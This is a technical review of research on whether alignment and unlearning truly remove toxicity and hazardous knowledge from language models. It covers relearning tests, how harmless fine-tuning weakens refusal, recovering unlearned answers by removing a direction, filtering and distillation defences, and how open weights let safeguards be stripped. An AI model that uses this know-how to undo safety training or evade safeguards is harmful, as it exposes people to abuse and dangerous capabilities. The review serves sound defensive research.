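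Researchers should run the same tests on the treated model and the control. One test should measure the probability each model gives to toxic continuations, because the generated text alone can hide a great deal. In the unlearning study, according to 凤凰网, some models did little better than guessing when choosing among four lettered answers. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right one first for most of the questions they had once known.

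Researchers can next try to switch the old behaviour back on without any training. They can restore activations to their former values, first neuron by neuron and then in large groups, and can remove the average offset between the old and new internal states. The last test showed that correct answers were still recoverable after two of the unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT. Removing a single direction raised the share of questions for which the model ranked the correct answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Researchers should also search for prompts that bring the behaviour back, and should test components they don't already suspect.

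A toxicity probe doesn't belong on this list, because a model that can no longer write insults but still recognises them would fail it while passing every other test. For many purposes, that model would be better than one that can't recognise insults.

A treated model could match the control in every comparison only because the search for remaining toxicity was too weak. The final test therefore has to be further training, which can search all the weights at once. REPO's result in Gemma-2B is the closest to a pass so far, but it still lacks a control.

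## What relearning shows

In GPT2-medium, fine-tuning on ten toxic examples restored 46% of the toxicity that DPO had removed and 29% of what REPO had removed. How strongly this suggests that the learned toxicity was still in the model depends on how fast a model that never saw toxic text would learn the same behaviour.

### An illustrative comparison

Bypass predicts fast relearning because of how gradient descent works. Suppose that a model's toxicity is the product of two numbers. The number *b* is how strongly some component promotes toxic words when it is active, and *a* is how strongly the rest of the network activates that component. In the original model, both are 1. Training on toxic text reduces the loss

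$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$$

and a training step with step size η makes these changes:

$$\Delta a = \eta\, b\,(1 - ab), \qquad \Delta b = \eta\, a\,(1 - ab)$$

Each number grows in proportion to the other. If *b* is intact, *a* recovers quickly. If both are small, each holds the other back. With η at 0.1, these invented models need the following numbers of steps to reach half of the original toxicity:

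| Illustrative model | *a* at the start | *b* at the start | Steps to half the original toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Aligned, with the toxic component bypassed | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Never exposed, with almost nothing in place | 0.1 | 0.1 | 24 |
| Never exposed, with most of the component in place | 0 | 0.8 | 9 |

The last row is possible because a model can learn much of what it needs to write insults from text that contains no insults. For example, novels describe what people are ashamed of, and dictionaries list rude words. The aligned model's 6 steps are strong evidence of bypass if the never-exposed model needs 24 steps, but weak evidence if it needs 9.

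Slow relearning is ambiguous too. Alignment training may have pushed the model so far from toxicity that further training must first undo the push, even though the toxic component is intact. Some defences work by making fine-tuning itself less effective. A single threshold can also mislead, because a control that starts more slowly may still catch up, as it did in the experiment with plot twists.

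### Toxicity after harmless fine-tuning

One way around the control problem is to fine-tune an aligned model on text without any toxicity. Such text can't teach the model to insult anyone, so if toxicity rises, the model probably had the ability already. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, measured this in six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They trained a small set of added weights on about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and left the original weights frozen. They then gave each model 2,400 prompts, mostly from RealToxicityPrompts, and counted how many continuations a hate-speech classifier rated as toxic:

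| Model | Base model | After the developer's tuning | After further harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Harmless fine-tuning raised toxicity in every model except Llama-2. In Gemma-2-2B, the developer's tuning had cut toxicity by about nine-tenths, and harmless fine-tuning reversed nearly all of that reduction. The high rates were partly due to the test prompts, since 1,000 of them were severely toxic and a model could score as toxic by repeating their words. But the pattern also appears in the 1,000 randomly sampled prompts. On those, Gemma-2-2B wrote 15 toxic continuations as a base model, 2 after the developer's tuning and 14 after the harmless fine-tuning.

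Hawkins and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models may have forgotten their safety training, in which case each should drift back towards its base model's toxicity. Or they may have picked up the style of the new data, in which case all should end up at similar rates. The researchers leave the question to future work, but their figures offer some evidence. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B returned almost exactly to their base rates, but Gemma-2B went well past its base rate, and Llama-2-7B moved slightly further from its own. Of the four models with a known base rate, the one with the highest base rate ended lowest and the one with the lowest ended highest. All six models finished between 5.8% and 8.8%, which fits the second explanation somewhat better. The evidence is thin because the base rates were fairly close together to begin with and each model had only one pass through the data.

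Harmless instructions contain few insults to learn from, so these results are good evidence that the developers' tuning had left the ability to produce toxic language in place. Unlike most relearning studies, they also bear directly on toxic language. The missing control, a model that had never seen toxic text, would still be useful because it might also become more toxic by this measure if the fine-tuning made it more likely to continue a hateful prompt in the same tone.

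The study also included fine-tuned models from other developers. One was a version of Gemma-2-2B altered to refuse fewer requests. Its toxicity was only 0.8%, so its low toxicity doesn't seem to depend on refusal. Fine-tuning for another language had no consistent effect on toxicity. On the severely toxic prompts, a German version of Llama-3.1-8B was less toxic than the original, and a Chinese version was more toxic.

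### Why harmless examples weaken refusal

Fine-tuning on harmless data also makes chat models answer dangerous requests that they used to refuse. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (June 2026) fine-tuned three chat models on two collections of ordinary instructions. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the requests in one safety test before fine-tuning, 62% after fine-tuning on the first collection, and 81% after fine-tuning on the second. The effect also varied by model. In Llama-3-8B, the first collection raised the rate only from 13% to 24%, but the second raised it to 79%.

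The team considered whether the fine-tuned model no longer recognised harmful requests or had simply become more willing to comply. They computed two directions in the internal states of Llama-3-8B. The harmfulness direction was the average state for harmless prompts minus the average state for harmful ones. The compliance direction used only harmful requests and was the average state during a harmful answer minus the average state during a refusal. In the middle layers, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so a model's internal state can change along one without changing much along the other.

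After harmless fine-tuning, the states for harmful requests had moved far towards compliance but only slightly towards the harmless side. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate clusters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more compliant generally. This makes sense, because nearly every example in an instruction dataset pairs a request with a response that complies.

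The projections alone show only a correlation, but using the compliance direction to choose training data gives better evidence. When the team left out the fifth of the examples that pushed most strongly towards compliance, the harmful-answer rate in Llama-3.1-8B rose to 33% instead of 62% in one comparison, and to 47% instead of 81% in another. Compliance therefore seems to be part of the cause, though the rate still rose considerably with the filtered data.

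These results concern dangerous requests, not toxic language. The instruction data contained no dangerous knowledge, so the dangerous knowledge in the models' answers must have survived safety training. But greater compliance can't easily explain why a model becomes more abusive when it is only continuing a sentence, since there is no request to comply with.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

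Retraining on harmless text may fail to revive an ability that a model still has, while retraining on harmful examples may teach the ability anew. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger addressed both problems for factual knowledge. They took facts that a model had supposedly unlearned, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. The facts were meant to be independent, like the years in which unrelated events took place, so that knowing one would not help the model guess another. If the model then answered questions about the other facts correctly, it must have kept them in its weights.

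This corresponds to a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the weights of the trained model, and *U* the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. In other words, the weights after unlearning would look no different, apart from random variation, if the true answer had been something else. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by a recovery rate:

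$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

They measured both accuracies on facts outside the retraining set. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, which they tested mostly on Llama 3 8B. One method raised the loss on the unwanted facts, another scrambled the internal states those facts produced, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. Even when unlearning badly damaged the model's other knowledge, retraining usually recovered most of the lost facts.

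The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much the unlearned model has recovered, because a model can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing. If the original model scores 70% on questions with four options, a model that knows nothing would score 25%, for a recovery rate of 36%. An unlearned model that scores 62% would have a recovery rate of about 88%, but would have recovered only 82% of the original's advantage over guessing. This correction is too small to change the conclusion.

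The controls are convincing evidence that the method can detect knowledge researchers know to be hidden and does not falsely indicate knowledge that was never there. One dataset paired invented names with random birthdays, so pretraining could not help. A model that had never learned these birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining on some of them. In another test, the researchers taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress them, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

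The method can also give a negative result. When a model had learned the birthdays through recent fine-tuning, recovery rates were below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Recently learned facts may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so there is reason to distrust unlearning tests that teach a model something new and then remove it.

Hu et al. and Łucki et al. reached similar conclusions with less retraining. Sepahvand et al. summarise their work as showing that a little fine-tuning can restore unlearned abilities, even when the examples have little to do with what the model was supposed to forget. Such tests take little compute, but Deeb and Roger point out that measurements of relearning time have lacked a reliable baseline.

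Their solution does not carry over to toxicity because insults are not independent facts. A model that learns to write one kind will probably write others. Researchers could train a model on obscenities and test it for threats, but they would need to compare it with a model never exposed to toxic text to find out how much of the effect was ordinary generalisation.

Successful relearning also doesn't show where in the network an ability was. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) restored harmful behaviour in a safety-trained model while keeping its weights closer to their starting point than harmless training would have. They also succeeded each time they confined the weight changes to randomly chosen directions. They attribute this to the many redundant parameters in a large model, which let training find a new route to the same output.

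### The compression argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a general theory of why further training undoes alignment so easily. According to this theory, a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining, as a stretched spring returns to its resting length. The paper calls this effect elasticity.

A language model's predictions can be used to compress text. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a token to which the model gave probability *p*, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training that lowers the model's loss on a text therefore also shortens the text's code. We can then describe how well a model has learned a dataset by how much it compresses that dataset.

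Next, the theory treats a model's whole training history as the compression of one combined collection. Call the pretraining data *D*₁, the alignment data *D*₂ and the data from any later fine-tuning *D*₃. If |*D*| is the size of a dataset, the combined probability of a text is an average weighted by size:

$$p = \frac{|D_1|\,p_1 + |D_2|\,p_2 + |D_3|\,p_3}{|D_1| + |D_2| + |D_3|}$$

The last step is to calculate what happens to the compression of the older datasets as a small amount of new data comes in. Ji and colleagues assume that the three datasets are independent and that the probabilities of texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. If *k* is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, they find that

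$$\text{change for the alignment data} \approx \text{constant} \times k \times \text{change for the pretraining data}$$

Pretraining data is often thousands of times larger than alignment data, so the theory predicts that later fine-tuning will disturb alignment far more than it disturbs pretraining. In the spring analogy, the large dataset is a stiff spring and the small one is a soft spring attached to it. Pulling on the pair mostly stretches the soft spring.

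The theorem explains less than the analogy suggests. In the formulas behind it, the change for the alignment data shrinks roughly as 1/*k* and the change for the pretraining data as 1/*k*², so if *k* is 1,000, the changes are about a thousandth and a millionth. Both are tiny, despite the large ratio between them, because the theory assumes that the model is still fitting all of its pretraining data as well. Real fine-tuning uses only the new data, and the order of training matters. The 2024 text also has a problem with the sign. The theorem's measure is a constant minus the compression rate, so an increase should mean better compression, but the text describes it as damage.

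In one experiment, researchers saved three copies of a model at successive points in its fine-tuning and had each copy write answers. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were as small as 0.0002. This fits the idea that models resist alignment, but the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

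In another experiment, the team fine-tuned models to write positive film reviews or safe answers, then trained them on a smaller number of examples of the opposite kind. The more positive or safe training a model had received, the higher it scored at first, the faster its score then fell, and the lower it ended up. Some of the faster fall is expected, because a strongly trained model gives the opposite examples lower probability, so they produce larger updates. The lower probability alone doesn't explain why these models ended up with lower scores than the others. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. It also appeared when the team first trained models to write negative reviews and then trained them on positive ones.

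Neither experiment included a never-exposed model, and a fall in the score doesn't prove that the model was returning specifically to its pretraining behaviour. The toxicity rates in the study by Hawkins and colleagues provide a rough check on whether models do return to it. Elasticity fits the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B well, but it doesn't explain why Gemma-2B overshot its base rate or why Llama-2 never moved towards its base rate.

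### Two models with the same output

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison with a model never trained on the unwanted material. (Lee, Bai and colleagues, who studied toxic vectors in GPT2-medium, are a different group.) Lee, Foote and colleagues pretrained one small language model on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on only the English text. They call the second model the oracle because it behaves as the first would if its Korean had been perfectly removed.

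They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models were almost indistinguishable. For comparison, they trained a model with random initial weights to copy the oracle in the same way. All three models now treated Korean text in nearly the same way, and the researchers tested how fast each would learn Korean.

Over 500 steps of training on Korean, the model that had once known the language learned it much faster than the oracle did. The fresh copy learned at about the oracle's speed. The researchers found the same pattern with models that had or had not learned multiplication and division. They also tried several learning rates and compared each model at its fastest, so the slower models weren't slow just because of a badly chosen learning rate.

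This is strong evidence that relearning can reveal differences that don't show in a model's output. Since the two copies behaved alike, the difference in speed must have come from what was left in the older model's weights. The result also matters for DPO, which trains a model only through its output probabilities. Training may not remove the underlying ability even when it makes the output match that of a never-exposed model almost perfectly.

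Lee, Foote and colleagues made ordinary unlearning more durable through distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce another model's output. They first suppressed the unwanted ability in a model, then distilled that model into a new one. The new model relearned the ability much more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model pretrained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the original unlearning was poor. In the arithmetic test, one unlearning method left the model with 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted problems and only 62% on the wanted ones, and its distilled copy relearned faster than the others.

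Training a fresh model is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They mixed random noise *N* into the weights of the suppressed model,

$$\theta_{\text{noised}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

and then trained the damaged model to copy the undamaged one. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both α and β at 1 the weights are entirely random. More noise made relearning slower but the repair longer. At the strongest settings, the model was about as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. On dangerous knowledge in the much larger Gemma-2-2B, the method also slowed relearning, but it lowered general knowledge scores by almost 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off.

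None of these experiments involved toxicity, and distillation might work less well for removing it. Distillation can leave out only what does not show in the first model's output, and a fresh model copies the whole probability distribution, including unlikely words. In the published examples from GPT2-medium after DPO, an obscenity was still among the five most probable next words, so a copy of that model would learn where obscenities fit.

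### Models that never saw the material

Filtering the pretraining data is a direct way to produce a model that was never exposed to a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for weapons-related biology. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the others on general tests but much worse on tests of weapons-related biology.

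The filtered models also still substantially resisted relearning after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. According to the team, a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to defeat safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid one such safeguard, called circuit breaking, but had no effect on what the filtered models knew. That is what we would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering keeps the model from learning it.

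Step counts from different studies are not directly comparable because the models and the amount of text per step differ. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, who may find good training data harder to get than computing time. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood further training combined with such prompts.

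In one failed experiment, the team trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject, hoping to make them more resistant. Instead, the models' scores on the knowledge test often rose, although the documents should not have taught them correct facts. The researchers suspect that the text made the models better at guessing which answers sounded right. In relearning tests generally, then, a higher score after fine-tuning does not always mean that knowledge has returned.

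Filtering has been much less effective against toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour could also lead them to behave badly. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts from a small number of documents, while toxicity is a behavioural tendency that requires little exact information. A model may therefore be able to work out how to be rude from general knowledge, even though it can't work out a laboratory procedure that way.

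*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* makes a similar distinction between the two. It cites Du and colleagues (2025), who found that the internal directions linked to refusal shifted substantially during post-training, while those linked to truthfulness did not.

If the explanation is right, a model never exposed to toxic text already has most of the parts needed to produce it, as in the last row of the illustrative table. Fast relearning after DPO would then be weak evidence that toxicity had survived. However, the filtered models are an imperfect control because filters miss some toxic text, the models had also gone through safety training, and the attacks tested a broader range of harmful behaviour than insults. A propensity can also leave a measurable trace. Writing plot twists depends more on habit than on exact knowledge, and the model that had once written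 them was well ahead of the control after 30 steps.

Fine-tuning on harmless data may therefore be a better test for remaining toxicity than fine-tuning on toxic examples. Researchers could pretrain two similar models, one with toxic text and one without, align both, and fine-tune both on the same ordinary instructions. If only the model that had seen toxic text became abusive again, general learning ability could not explain the difference.

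## Whether a model should keep its knowledge of toxicity

Moderation tools and chat models need some knowledge of toxicity to recognise abuse, so removing all of it could make them worse at this. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made a model less likely to write such text but also worse at identifying it. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites evidence that detoxifying the data also marginalises dialects and mentions of minority identities.

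### Adding toxic text to pretraining

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They started from the finding that alignment bypasses learned toxicity. They reasoned that if training can't easily remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, it may be better to strengthen that knowledge so that later methods can act on it more precisely.

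Their argument depends on how a model stores features. It has to represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. For a feature with direction *v* (a vector of length 1), the team defines entanglement as the largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

Entanglement makes it harder to suppress toxicity without affecting other features. Subtracting 4 units of the toxic direction from a state also shifts the state by 3.2 units along a direction whose overlap with the toxic direction is 0.8, but by only 0.8 units if the overlap is 0.2. In a toy transformer with 12 features and a residual stream of four numbers, adding training examples of a rare feature made that feature less entangled.

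They then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

Linear probes on the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention step) detected toxicity slightly better in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. Accuracy rose by only about 0.9 percentage points on average, but probes on more heads reached high accuracy. This matters because steering shifts the activity of 30 selected heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The team did not measure entanglement in the Olmo models, so the link to the toy result is indirect.

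The table compares the model without 4chan text and the one with 10%. Toxicity is the Perspective score on a sample of RealToxicityPrompts, from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text:

| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 2.60 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 31.0 | 2.62 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
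| Weak steering | 24.8 | 2.63 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 2.72 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 2.88 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 2.68 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 2.71 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan text was much more toxic than the other model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The DPO result is the most convincing because the two models' losses are almost equal and the 4chan model's toxicity score is less than half the other's. Steering is harder to judge because it damaged the 4chan model more. At a loss of about 2.85, the two models are equally toxic on these prompts, though the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. When 4chan text made up more than 10% to 15% of the training data, toxicity after steering or DPO began to rise again.

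With strong steering, an automated jailbreak attack succeeded on 38.5% of requests against the 4chan model and 46% against the other model. With only 200 requests, that gap could be due to chance.

These were small models with little training, and 4chan is far more abusive than ordinary web text, so the 10% figure may not apply to larger models. The versions with more 4chan text were also trained on more text overall, and no comparison model was trained on the same amount of harmless forum text. Li and colleagues did not test how easily the toxicity returns, which is the biggest gap for the question of removal. Steering changes no weights, so anyone who runs the 10% model without it gets a score of 46.1, well above the 31.2 of the model trained without 4chan text.

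A model may be able to learn from harmful material without being trained on it in its original form. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Under ordinary text generation, the least safe base model was the one trained only on safe text. The others were also trained on harmful documents that the researchers had rewritten to explain the danger, turned into examples of refusal or, in some versions, marked with a warning token. The safest base models were trained on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of training, and this material was introduced afterwards. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing about harm, because these models were also trained on examples of refusal.

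### Whether recognising toxicity makes a model less toxic

In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) looked for a direct link between the information about toxicity that a model encodes internally and the toxicity of the text it generates. They examined more than 20 models, mainly from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. Each model generated 25 continuations for each of about 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and the team recorded the highest toxicity score in each set of 25.

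They also averaged the model's internal states over the prompt and over the continuation. They then used linear probes to predict the toxicity of both the prompt and the continuation from each average, which gives four measurements per layer. The correlation between predicted and actual scores shows how strongly the states encode toxicity. It was highest in the first third of the layers, whereas the toxic vectors that Lee, Bai and colleagues listed in GPT2-medium were in the second half. The two findings are compatible if early layers represent toxicity and later ones convert that representation into words.

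In the main comparison, of six base models and their instruction-tuned versions, models whose states encoded the prompt's toxicity more strongly while writing produced less toxic continuations of toxic prompts, with a correlation of −0.89. However, the base models' toxicity scores all lay between 0.58 and 0.63, and the tuned models' between 0.21 and 0.42. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between the two groups, and almost anything that instruction tuning changes consistently would correlate with toxicity. Less toxic writing could also be the cause of the stronger encoding. If a tuned model deflects toxic prompts and continues harmless ones normally, its states while writing will differ depending on which kind of prompt it received.

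Waldis and colleagues argue that information about toxicity helps a model avoid it. To test for this causal effect, they skipped one layer at a time, from layer 2 to layer 10, in the base OLMo model. Toxicity rose by 2.0 points out of 100 on average and by 6.2 points when they skipped layer 7, which encodes the prompt's toxicity strongly. Profanity rose by as much as 16 points, but threats hardly increased. These results support their view only weakly, because skipping a layer removes everything the layer does, and a damaged model might repeat more of the prompt's swear words. Removing only the toxic direction, with a random direction as a control, would be a more precise test.

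Their case study of detoxified models fits this view poorly. They compared Llama-2, Llama-3 and Aya-23 with versions that another group had trained with DPO to be less toxic. On toxic prompts, toxicity scores fell from 0.63 to 0.33 for Llama-2, from 0.63 to 0.29 for Llama-3 and from 0.37 to 0.18 for Aya-23. The probes worked worse after DPO in all four measurements, particularly in the upper layers. They should have worked better if the models had become less toxic by representing toxicity more strongly. The probes also became worse at predicting the prompt's word count, so DPO had changed much more than toxicity. A model can evidently write less toxic text even when probes are worse at detecting toxicity from its internal states.

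A model trained to be less toxic need not lose all its information about toxicity. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), researchers trained models with about a billion parameters to be less toxic, and new probes still detected toxicity with high accuracy afterward. The paper leaves open whether the models had lost the processing that produces toxic text or had only stopped expressing it.

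Together, these studies suggest that exposing a model to toxicity helps developers control it. They offer weaker evidence that the model's own ability to recognize toxicity restrains it.

### Abusive language and dangerous knowledge

The case for keeping knowledge is strongest for abusive language. A model may have to moderate comments, translate a threatening letter for the police or summarise a harassment complaint. These tasks require understanding what makes the words abusive, which often depends on context.

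Dangerous technical knowledge differs from toxicity because a model can learn to refuse questions on a technical subject it knows almost nothing about. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for such knowledge. They pretrained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and hid individual medical words and phrases from them. The largest model's answers to consumer health questions were mostly wrong or incoherent. After the researchers trained it to refuse such questions, it did so about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, and its refusal rate on ordinary requests was not noticeably higher.

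They explain this by saying that the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. If so, finer distinctions should be harder, and the filtered models did have trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. The explanation also suggests why the approach would fail for toxicity. A model trained on filtered text still sees words such as "pig" and "trash" in harmless sentences, so an insult made from them doesn't look unfamiliar.

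Blocking whole dangerous documents worked less well. The resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so keeping knowledge out of a model does not automatically make refusal easy to teach.

### Who holds the weights

Despite these benefits, keeping knowledge of toxicity carries a risk, because anyone who has the model's weights can try to reactivate it. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies. Users can leave out steering, delete a system that watches for warning tokens, or fine-tune the model on any data. A company that instead serves the model through an interface can keep these protections running and use the model's representation of toxicity to monitor its output.

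Closed models are less exposed to tampering than open ones, but jailbreak prompts work through an interface too, and weights can leak. O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering training data is therefore useful for closed models as well. They add that a model that resists many kinds of tampering probably lacks the dangerous ability. They suggest that a company could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let the model access it only for trusted users. This would work for laboratory procedures, but it is unclear how a database could store a tendency to insult people.

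Restoring hazardous technical knowledge to a model would also cost an attacker much more than restoring toxicity. According to O'Brien and colleagues, producing a widely used set of fairly harmless documents and test questions about hazardous subjects cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to obtain. Abusive text is free on public forums. Even complete removal would therefore protect an open-weight model much less against abuse than against the misuse of technical knowledge. There is a strong case for never teaching such a model dangerous facts, but erasing its understanding of insults would remove a useful ability and provide little protection.

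### Recognising abuse without producing it

A model that understands toxic text but can't write it would be an appealing compromise. Representation erasure is poorly suited to producing one because it trains a model's final states to look the same for toxic and harmless text. Orgad and colleagues came closer by deleting weights, which impaired the model's ability to give harmful answers more than its ability to recognize harmful requests, but a little fine-tuning largely undid the effect.

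Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to keep the two abilities apart from the start. Their method, SLUNG, leaves toxic tokens in the text but doesn't reward the model for predicting them. If *l* is 1 for a toxic token and 0 for any other, the simplest version of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t (1 - l_t)\,\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

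Suppose a document says that a man called his colleague a worthless idiot and that she left in tears. Training does not reward the model for predicting "idiot", but the model has to take the insult into account to predict "tears". A second version of the training also penalises the model for giving toxic tokens a high probability.

The team applied SLUNG to the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo-1B's pretraining, after replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Linear probes on the resulting models recognised toxic comments better than probes on the original model, and also better than probes on a model trained normally on the same documents. The SLUNG models also wrote much less toxic text than the normally trained model. Training on only the harmless sentences from Reddit, a kind of control that the 4chan experiment lacked, did not improve recognition,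 so the gain came from the toxic text and not from a new style of writing.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors without rewarding it for predicting their names. The model used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. It answered fully correctly 20.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model lost some knowledge, but it could describe the invented authors while rarely using their names.

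None of this shows that the separation lasts. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues did not test how quickly the models would learn to write toxic text if fine-tuned on it, and they leave resistance to jailbreaks to future work. The models would probably learn quickly, since even models that never saw toxic text may need little training to write insults.

A model's ability to recognise toxic text can also be used to produce it. Lee, Bai and colleagues, for example, used a probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxic text. Someone could also generate many texts without steering and use the model to pick out the abusive ones. If one text in 1,000 is abusive, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same search is much less useful for dangerous knowledge, because recognising that a text describes a weapon doesn't establish whether the instructions would work.
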